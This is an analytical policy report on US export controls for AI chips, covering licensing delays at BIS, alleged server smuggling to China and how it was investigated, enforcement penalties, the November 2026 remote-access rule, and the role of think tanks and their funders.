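This is only a rough measure of workload. The second figure combines applications from 2023 with positions from 2024, and 14 of those positions were vacant at the end of the year. Leaving out the vacant positions raises the figure to about 186. Many people in the unit write rules or negotiate with other governments instead of deciding licences, and their work changed too. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465 a year, while requests to classify products fell from 5,577 to 3,700.

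Applications also vary in difficulty. In March 2020 BIS took over the licensing of certain firearms from the State Department, and an application for a routine shipment of rifles probably takes much less thought than one for 250 AI servers. GAO noted that BIS's figures don't show how much time each task takes, and recommended long-term workforce planning.

### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, about a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023. The average application took 62 days, up from 38 in 2023. In April 2026, a Bloomberg investigation (reprinted by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*) reported a higher average of 76 days for the first half of 2025, based on data the Semiconductor Industry Association had collected from its members.

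Exporters reported much longer waits in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, with more than half of responding firms giving averages above 180 days. The figures cover different things, so they can all be correct.

| Average time | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | Fiscal 2023 | All applications that BIS processed |
| 60 days | Calendar 2024 | All applications that BIS processed |
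| 62 days | Calendar 2025 | All applications that BIS processed |
| 76 days | First half of 2025 | Chip-industry exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK |
| Over 180 days at 56% of firms | Survey, January–March 2026 | Each firm's own average; mostly large chip companies |

The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and CSIS warned that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. It also gave equal weight to a firm with one difficult application and a firm with hundreds of easy ones.

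BIS's averages leave out undecided applications. If officials set the hardest cases aside, the average can stay near 60 days while some exporters wait for years. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), companies reported applications pending for one to two years, and most said that comparable ones had previously taken one to three months.

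If the 2024 average was already 60 days, most of the increase between 2023 and 2025 came before President Trump took office in January 2025. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023 and blame his administration for the difference, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The 60-day figure comes from a report in which the administration was defending its own record, and Warren was still asking for the separate annual report on 2024.

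### Competing explanations for the delays

Staff losses alone don't seem to explain the delays. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's employees had left by April 2026, according to TTNews. That would leave about 175 people to handle 30,500 applications, or roughly 174 each, the same as in 2023. This estimate ignores new hires and the dates when people left.

Lost expertise may matter more. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that BIS had too few people who understood semiconductors and took a long time to assign an officer to a case. In April, BIS extended a deadline for chip designers in allied countries from April 13 to the end of the year, saying it needed more time to process their applications (S&P Global, 2026).

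Another explanation concerns Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, while his predecessors had rarely looked at individual cases. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, so spending five minutes on each would take over eight hours. Kessler reportedly has software to speed up his reviews. Early in 2025, licensing officers were also ordered to suspend all processing, and TTNews reported that the pause was still in effect in March.

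The exporters' accounts fit this explanation fairly well. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage, pending guidance from BIS's leaders. A shortage of licensing officers would more likely delay applications at the start.

The administration disputes much of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that 62 days was well within the 90-day limit and about the same as in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, and that closer control by senior officials had not caused a backlog. The same person said that chip exports to allies need a licence only if the product could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day cases are less routine than they sound.

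The shutdown can't explain the 76-day average, because that average covers the first half of the year. A drop in applications would explain much of the fall in the number processed, but it should have shortened waiting times.

The administration also says it is deliberately stricter, and a White House spokesman said the days of "rubberstamping" were over. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while the bureau granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. But strictness explains refusals better than delays, since a strict official can refuse an application quickly.

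Decisions on AI chips also look less strict than this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS received applications to send China about 3.4 million AI chips and approved about 880,000, roughly a quarter, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). Applications for some of the rest may still have been pending. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (2026) that the department was facing scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

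Most likely, processing had already slowed in 2024, and the pause, the loss of experienced staff and holds by senior officials then made some cases much slower. A breakdown of applications by destination and stage, including those still undecided, would test this. In her letter to the department, Warren asked whether Kessler was reviewing applications personally and whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly. If the committees are not, departments have no working way to settle disputes within the 90 days.

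The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) noted signs of more regulatory activity in the second half of 2026. The November rule will also bring more applications. Data centres that already supply Chinese-headquartered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An operator that takes a month to prepare its application will have about 60 days left for a decision, slightly less than the average decision took in 2025.

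## Finding and preventing chip smuggling

Licensing officers only see exporters who apply for a licence. Smugglers usually send restricted chips to China through a buyer in a third country. The people best placed to notice are BIS investigators, the FBI, and compliance staff at the companies that make, sell and house the chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers, in a case that involved people in most of these jobs.

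### The server case

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lays out allegations against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Liaw and Chang allegedly had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer allegedly assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China, while false paperwork named Company-1 as the final user.

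Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went to China in all, but give no total. Press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers, which is more than prosecutors have alleged.

Only Sun's part has gone beyond allegation. He pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. Liaw's trial, originally set for November 2026, is now due to start in March 2027. The delay followed his lawyer's disclosure of a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro,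 according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

| Person or claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sun | Pleaded guilty to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice; sentencing in September 2027 |
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; has left Supermicro's board |
| Chang | Has not appeared in court |
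| Supermicro | Not a defendant; says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme |
| $2.5 billion bought by Company-1 | Alleged |
| At least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 | Alleged |

### How companies check their customers

In a chip or server company, engineers usually classify the products and other staff check the buyers. Checking a buyer's name against the Entity List takes seconds with software, but smugglers use names that aren't on it. Cadence, the design-software company, sold to a Chinese military university that was already on the list but was buying under another name. To catch that, somebody has to compare addresses, owners and staff, often in Chinese-language records.

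When Company-1 was buying, a seller could ship advanced chips to much of Southeast Asia without a licence, so whether Company-1's orders were legal depended largely on who would end up with the servers. A compliance officer can't see that directly, but can ask whether what the buyer says about itself makes sense.

A hardware specialist would start with electricity. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 8,300 of them. At about 10 kilowatts each, they would draw between 50 and 83 megawatts before cooling. A data centre of that size needs a large grid connection, and a buyer who has one can easily prove it. Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage. New AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so any seller should worry about a customer who leaves them in boxes in a rented warehouse.

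The manufacturer sent auditors in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had prepared thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies, for inspections at Company-1's storage sites, while the real machines were already in China. Auditors who only count boxes and read serial numbers will miss such dummies. They can detect them by plugging in twenty machines picked at random and querying the chips for their identities, though this takes longer and needs somebody who knows how to do it.

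The harder problem for the compliance team was that the alleged organisers included a co-founder who sat on the company's board. Supermicro told CNN that it "maintains a robust compliance program", and prosecutors describe that team as a target of the deception. But a compliance officer who doubts a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars needs the authority to stop it even if a founder wants it to go through. Other companies have this problem too. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

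Chip designers are a step further from the end users. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, whose customers may rent them out to others. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that these end users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He is right, but the law still requires a company to look beyond its first buyer. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren quoted the relevant provisions in a March 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. "Knowledge" of a violation includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and officials may infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. BIS's guidance treats "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid bad news about a customer, as an aggravating factor.

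Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. It is meant to verify a chip's identity and location beyond Nvidia's immediate customers. Huang conceded at the hearing that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers' customers are the least likely to accept it. In the same testimony, Huang announced a Chief Compliance Officer, a Vice President of Global Intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls.

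### How the government builds a case

Investigations often start with an analyst comparing records from separate sources. Customs data may show a firm importing thousands of servers, while company filings show that it was founded last year and the local grid operator's records show no large power connection in its name. Intelligence reports or a tip from a competitor may link the firm to a Chinese buyer. This evidence doesn't prove a crime, but it helps an agent decide which of many odd-looking companies to subpoena.

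BIS can also check in person, before it grants a licence or after the goods have shipped. Export control officers do much of this work from embassies and consulates, and they depend on the host government for access. BIS completed 1,509 of these end-use checks in 2023 across all controlled products, from chips to firearms. Reuters reported in 2025 that posts for these officers in China were vacant and that the acting director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement was retiring.

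The server case shows how a check can fail. Before a Commerce Department inspection of Company-1's purchases, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Prosecutors also allege that Sun lied to the Commerce officer during the inspection. An officer trained as an investigator might notice nervous hosts or fresh glue, while one who knows servers would want to open a case and look for the chips. Few officers are likely to be good at both, so it would make sense to send an engineer on the largest checks.

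The evidence includes surveillance footage of Sun and the broker preparing the dummies. Prosecutors also describe messages on encrypted apps about quantities, delivery addresses in China and how to keep the compliance team from finding out. BIS's special agents worked on the case with the FBI. In cases like this one, agents have to match messages to orders, payments and shipments, and many of the records are abroad or in Chinese.

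Engineers rejoin the case when it nears court. A prosecutor has to show that the goods needed a licence, so a BIS engineer formally determines what they were and which control-list entry covered them. Classifying a B200 is easy because it is far above the limits, but identifying the goods can be harder. If the servers are in China, the engineer can't examine them and must use serial numbers, parts lists and purchase orders to establish which chips were inside. The engineer then has to explain this evidence to jurors who have never heard of performance density, and a defence lawyer will look for gaps in it.

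### Workload and penalties

According to BIS's budget request for 2026, each agent had an average of 26 open cases and 19 leads. An agent who did nothing else would have about five working days a year for each case or lead. A case like the one against Liaw, with suspects in several countries and a year or more of messages, could occupy a team for months, so most of the other cases and leads must wait.

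In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that the bureau's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. He asked Congress for enough money to more than double the unit's 299 positions. He also said that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and highlighted three recent settlements.

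| Company | Penalty | What the case involved |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment |
| Cadence | $95 million (BIS's administrative penalty) | Illegal export of chip-design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Diversion of microelectronics and automotive software to a company on the Entity List |

These sums are large enough to give every equipment maker's board a reason to pay for a better compliance department. They are weaker evidence that fines deter AI chip smuggling, because none of the three cases was about AI chips and all three companies are established firms with assets to seize and reputations to protect. Company-1's executives could close the business and open another. Deterring people like that requires the threat of prison, and the most serious charge in the server case carries up to 20 years. But a criminal conviction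 requires proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt, whereas BIS can fine a company for many violations without proving intent, so an overloaded unit that wants results will be tempted to pursue fines instead.

### How many chips get through

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the number from court cases, market prices, trade statistics and interviews. An engineer can test such an estimate by calculating it in more than one way.

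The simplest method is to add up the cases that prosecutors have made public. The server case contributes at least $510 million. A letter from the Office of Rep. Amo cites a smuggling ring, broken up in December 2025, that exported at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. According to Constantin, prosecutors also charged a California man in the autumn of 2026 with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At the server prices assumed above:

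$510m + $160m + $300m = $970m

$970m ÷ $500,000 ≈ 1,900 servers ≈ 16,000 chips

$970m ÷ $300,000 ≈ 3,200 servers ≈ 26,000 chips

If the allegations are true, this is a minimum, because it leaves out smugglers who haven't been caught. It covers shipments over more than one year, so it can't be compared directly with an annual figure. The $510 million alone amounts to 8,000 to 14,000 chips in about three weeks. If a single scheme could move that many in three weeks of 2025, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range for all of 2024 looks too low.

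Market investigations give a higher figure. Banks and Warren cited a Financial Times estimate that China obtained at least $1 billion of advanced AI processors in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls in 2025. The same conversion gives 16,000 to 27,000 chips for the quarter, or 64,000 to 107,000 a year. That is roughly comparable to the median of 140,000, though one quarter is a poor basis for a yearly rate, since buyers may well have rushed to smugglers just after the new restriction.

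A hardware specialist can question several of these inputs. Smuggled chips often sell above list price, and if buyers paid 50% extra, the same billion dollars bought a third fewer chips. The senators also cited a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's GPU imports in one year. Some of those chips went into Malaysian data centres, and customs categories can mix data-centre GPUs with gaming graphics cards. Someone who knows how much electricity the country's new data centres draw could estimate how many chips they hold and compare that with the imports. The difference would be a better guide to diversion than the imports alone.

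Estimated smuggling is also small compared with legal trade. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved about 880,000 AI chips for export to China, several times the median estimate for a year of smuggling. Approved chips may never ship, and smugglers can supply models such as the B200 that China cannot buy legally. Even so, if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, licensing decisions now matter more than smuggling.

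### What the November rule asks of companies

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia. The rule involves data-centre operators and cloud companies much more in this work. Compliance staff at a server maker can check a buyer once per order, but a cloud company now has to keep track of what its customers rent, because they can cross the rule's threshold without anyone buying a chip. For example, a customer with a Chinese parent company is below the threshold if it rents 500 H100s, but if it later rents 300 more, the operator needs a licence.

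Ownership can also change during a contract. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean customer, the computing power that customer rents starts to count. Operators will want contracts that require customers to report such changes and let the operator cut off service. They will also need staff who understand both a cluster's inventory and a chain of holding companies. A small data-centre firm in Thailand or Brazil is unlikely to have anyone who can do both today.

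Such firms would normally turn to BIS for advice, and they may get less of it than before. Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS publication written with University of Georgia experts, that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposed steps to keep the burden on companies manageable. Detailed guidance does have a drawback, because smugglers can learn from it which checks to prepare for. But when a firm misreads the rule, an agent who already has 26 cases gets another, and a phone call with a BIS engineer would have been less work for everyone.

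### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the Commerce Department

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Huang told the committee that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Five days after the hearing, the department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working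 on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The alleged diversion is consistent with Huang's account of his beliefs, but it suggests that Nvidia's checks on this customer were poor.

His public position has changed. In May 2025 he told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," but at the hearing he said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Prosecutors date the $510 million of alleged shipments to the weeks just before his 2025 remark. The timing doesn't show that he knew about them, but it does show why officials shouldn't accept a seller's assurances in place of an inspection.

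In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) separately reported claims by former employees that the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. A second CBS News report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), said that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

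Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026), a summary of the CBS report, adds that one source said 50 or 60 investigations were cut down after meetings with Jensen Huang and Nvidia's chief counsel, Tim Teter. Teter reportedly spoke with Kessler several times a day. Lutnick's spokesperson called the claims "completely false".

The sources are anonymous, and some may have left the department on bad terms. Kessler's testimony offers a more innocent explanation, since agents with 45 cases and leads each will let many of them lapse without being told to. BIS also helped bring the server case, which seems unlikely under a general ban on pursuing cases involving Nvidia's chips. But overwork would slow investigations of every product, while the former officials describe a halt in one group of cases. The case files could help settle this, because they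 should show when each investigation stopped, who, if anyone, decided to stop it, and whether cases unrelated to Nvidia stopped at the same rate. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

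## Research and advice from think tanks, nonprofits and Congress

BIS staff deal with one application or investigation at a time, and few can spare a month to study whether a control works or what should replace it. Researchers at think tanks, nonprofits and commercial firms do much of that work. Congressional staff use some of their research to write bills, question officials and press BIS to act.

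### From an official's question to a draft text

The most useful research starts with a decision that somebody has to make. BIS faced such a decision in October 2023, when it asked the public what to do about Chinese developers who rent controlled chips from cloud companies. Heim and Egan (2023) responded within two months with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which mostly recommended steps the Commerce Department could try. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI, with regulators inspecting cloud companies' customer records and usage logs. No regulator has that power worldwide, so even an official who agreed with the whole paper could not put the plan into effect.

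The next job is to collect evidence, such as chip specifications, trade records, rental contracts and the text of the law. This goes wrong when people assume the other side won't adapt. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden-era controls, gives examples from government. The 2022 rule's drafters underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The A800 escaped the rule's limit on data rate, and a manufacturer could also evade that limit by understating the rate or leaving it adjustable after the sale. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit in the controls.

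Interviews with industry provide information that no public record covers, such as what a customer check costs or how much a slower link hurts a training run. But the people who have this information also have money at stake. Nvidia argues that renting out American chips ties foreign developers to American technology, while supporters of controls think the same rentals help Chinese competitors catch up. To settle this, a researcher would need to find out what renters do when a provider cuts them off, rather than ask more chip companies.

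Then comes an estimate, which officials tend to remember longer than its assumptions. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's rented computing power at the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, enough to raise its total by about 60%. That implies a base of about 1.1 million. IAPS took the 670,000 from an article in The Substrate, and a reader can compare it with the rentals that have become public. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites a deal by Tencent for 15,000 B200s in Japan and the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. If INF Tech's chips were also B200s:

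(15,000 + 2,300) × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 39,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 6% of the estimate. The rest may well exist, since Alibaba and ByteDance also rent in Southeast Asia, but a Senate aide who repeats the 60% figure should know that outsiders can check little of it.

Sound advice can also come too late to shape a rule. Kurland's CSIS assessment of the remote-access rule appeared two days after BIS released the text. Companies could use it at once, but outside advice can now affect only a later revision.

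Researchers usually offer officials several options, but an option is useless if no agency can administer it. In 2023, for example, cloud companies did not have to record where their customers were or which chips they used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore have enforced a ban on renting chips to customers in China only against providers it could later prove had known where those customers were. Tan adds that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware, so providers would have to do most of the checking.

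Briefings also lose detail. In the House debate on remote access in January 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covered any "foreign person" whose access the Commerce Secretary judged a serious risk. His description fits the Senate's version of the bill, which has similar examples. The difference did not affect the vote, but members who rely on such a summary may not know how much power they are granting.

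### Remote access, from early papers to a rule

BIS had advised that its rules did not cover rented computing power. This mattered little until October 2022, when new controls gave Chinese companies a reason to rent access to chips they could no longer buy. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from May 2023, explained how the law applied depending on where a data centre was and who owned it. Alibaba, for example, could legally fill a data centre in Virginia with chips that it could not import into China.

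CSET's analysts concluded that under the existing regulations BIS could regulate cloud services only through its controls on what "US persons" do. They advised against this because foreign cloud companies could take Americans off their China sales teams, and American companies would bear most of the burden. A CSET follow-up examined a narrower control that would cover cloud services for China's military, security and intelligence agencies.

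In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published that October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check their customers as banks do. A company would have to verify the identity and owners of any customer who rented more than a set amount of computing power, and keep records. In a comment to BIS two months later, they said they preferred this to a ban because a cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. They recommended barring only organisations on the Entity List from large-scale use, while keeping the option of cutting off access more widely.

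CSET also opposed a general control in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, judging that the drawbacks outweighed the limited benefits. In an article excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Tim Fist of CNAS described the think tank's approach as "surgical" and contrasted it with factions that wanted to ban everything. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) then set out a broader role for cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators.

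Congress was less cautious. The House passed a first Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In November 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on gaps in the export controls, and the Wall Street Journal reported on INF Tech's chips in Indonesia. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill 51–0, and the full House then passed it 369–22. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to inform two committees before issuing rules on remote access, but would not need their approval.

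After the vote, outside groups focused on the Senate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted in February that the bill would require more customer checks. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed both versions in June. IAPS, which saw a loophole in the Senate's definition of cloud services, gave the most detailed help with wording.

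The Senate text covered only "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent bare machines. A Chinese company could still have trained the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the underlying systems. IAPS drafted a replacement clause that added such platforms, and warned that including finished software, as the House text appears to do, would let BIS decide who may use American AI models.

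The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group was preparing a rule. The rule came out in November and relied on BIS's existing power over chip exports, which CSET had not counted as a way to reach cloud services. Tan had described this power in May, though government lawyers would have known about it without a think tank's advice.

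| | Heim and Egan's comment, 2023 | House bill, January 2026 | Rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Entity List organisations, at first | Any foreign person, if the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk | Companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations to train a model | None | 12 million units of total processing performance |
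| Legal basis | Changes to the export rules | New power from Congress | Existing power over chip exports |

The two thresholds measure different things, but an engineer can compare them. Suppose that a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on H100s running at 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run:

Operations per second per chip: 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴

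Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

The rule's threshold is about 760 H100s, so it applies to customers nearly forty times smaller. INF Tech's chips would be about seven times the threshold, although Tan considers them far too few to train a new frontier model.

The rule probably still allows Chinese companies to rent from data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, not to domestic sales. Tan had warned that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent there. The Senate bill could therefore still matter.

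### How much the research mattered

Several parts of the rule resemble what researchers had proposed, including a threshold for computing power and checks on who owns the customer. But its central choice is to restrict Chinese customers in general, which CSET, Heim and Egan had all advised against. Their advice depended on conditions in 2023. CSET expected little benefit while the gap between Chinese and foreign computing power remained fairly small, and Heim and Egan opposed country-wide limits only "at this stage". Some of them may have changed their minds by 2026.

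Other causes have more support in the public record. None of the four members who spoke in the House debate cited a study, though one mentioned the November hearing, and hearings are a common way for research to reach Congress. The law firm Latham & Watkins attributes the House vote partly to the chip controls themselves, which had drawn attention to the gap.

The scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive is the obvious alternative explanation for the remote access rule. It probably sped up the rule but did not start it, because officials were already working on the rule in August. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the administration had resisted further limits on foreign access before the scandal. In November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*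 noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

Researchers described the gap and worked out possible designs years before the government acted, but nobody has shown that the Treasury and National Security Council staff who wrote the rule used that work. Influence on bill text is easier to trace. If the Senate adopts IAPS's clause about services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, it will be fairly obvious where the wording came from.

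### Where researchers work and who pays them

| Employer | Main product | Main funding | Closeness to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, CSIS | Reports, events, testimony | Foundations, companies, governments | Regular contact with officials |
| CSET | Public data, legal and technical analysis | Philanthropy | Comments and briefings |
| RAND | Long studies, many for federal agencies | Mostly US government contracts | Works directly for agencies, sometimes on classified material |
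| IAPS, GovAI | Policy briefs, bill wording, academic papers | Philanthropy | Comments and briefings |
| Epoch AI | Estimates and datasets | Philanthropy, commissioned work | Indirect, through people who use its figures |
| Congressional offices and committees | Bills, hearings, letters, investigations | Taxes | Write the text that members vote on |
| SemiAnalysis, Rhodium Group | Market and policy analysis | Subscribers and clients | Indirect, through readers in government and industry |

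Security think tanks offer the most contact with officials. CNAS (2022) hosted Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, for a public conversation twenty days after the first chip rule. At CSIS, several programmes work on chip policy, including the Wadhwani AI Center, the Strategic Technologies Program and an economics programme with a chair in international business. This suits an engineer who wants to work beside trade economists, but such jobs involve a lot of time on events and press calls.

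AI governance nonprofits usually give their staff more time for a single question. Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when he wrote to BIS, and GovAI's papers often read like academic work. IAPS focuses more on current bills. US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, which is one reason the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has a separate advocacy arm, FDD Action.

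Congressional staff have the most influence over a bill's wording but the least time to work on it. A staff member may cover chips along with sanctions and arms sales, and the House bill had to change ten sections of the export-control law without causing unintended changes. Committees also differ in power. Senate Banking handles export-control bills, while the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates and recommends but cannot send a bill to the floor itself. Its chairman praised the remote-access rule on the day it was released, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

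Commercial analysts often know the hardware best. SemiAnalysis employs people who follow chip production closely enough to forecast it, and sells their research to investors and technology companies. Policy researchers rely heavily on such work, but much of the underlying data is behind a paywall, so a congressional aide may have to trust a number without seeing how the firm calculated it. Some clients also stand to gain or lose from the rules under discussion.

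### Funders and a shared outlook

Critics say that a few donors and a small circle of authors narrow the advice that Washington gets. The circle is small enough that Heim was an author of the customer-check scheme, the comment to BIS, *Governing Through the Cloud*, and Sastry and colleagues' broad case for governing compute. Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave $55 million to start CSET and has supported work at RAND, GovAI and Epoch AI, partly out of concern about catastrophic risks from AI.

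The public learned from a Politico report in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft reporting requirements for powerful AI systems in President Biden's executive order on AI. This influence was much more direct than any shown for the remote-access rule. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

The defence of this shared funding is that people who receive it disagree with each other in print. CSET advised against a control on cloud computing that many in Congress wanted. The remote-access papers support this defence fairly well, since they gave officials reasons to do less. Corporate money, the main alternative, creates a clearer conflict of interest when the donor sells chips.

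A shared outlook may have more effect on which questions people study. Heim and Egan set their threshold to catch the next generation of the largest models, which makes sense if the worry is frontier AI. But a police force can track a minority group with far less computing power. CSET's narrower option would have covered that case, so the field did not ignore it, but a funder that wants to test its own assumptions could pay for more such work.

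The shared vocabulary also makes it easy to miss a disagreement about aims. Supporters of a global pause want to restrain American developers as well as Chinese ones, while most House members who spoke for the bill wanted to keep America ahead. Both groups can support the same customer checks. A researcher who wants a pause might still speed up the race by helping to write a rule that applies only to America's rivals.

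### Tension with China and the concentration of power

The strongest evidence that controls raise tension comes from 2025. After the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals in many powerful magnets. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce. China was also responding to tariffs, as Tan notes, so the episode doesn't show how it would react to a chip control alone.

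Tan also argues that the United States can cut off rented computing power only once, and that doing so early would give up a threat that might be worth more later. The United States may also lose sight of what Chinese developers are doing, because American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from US cloud companies.

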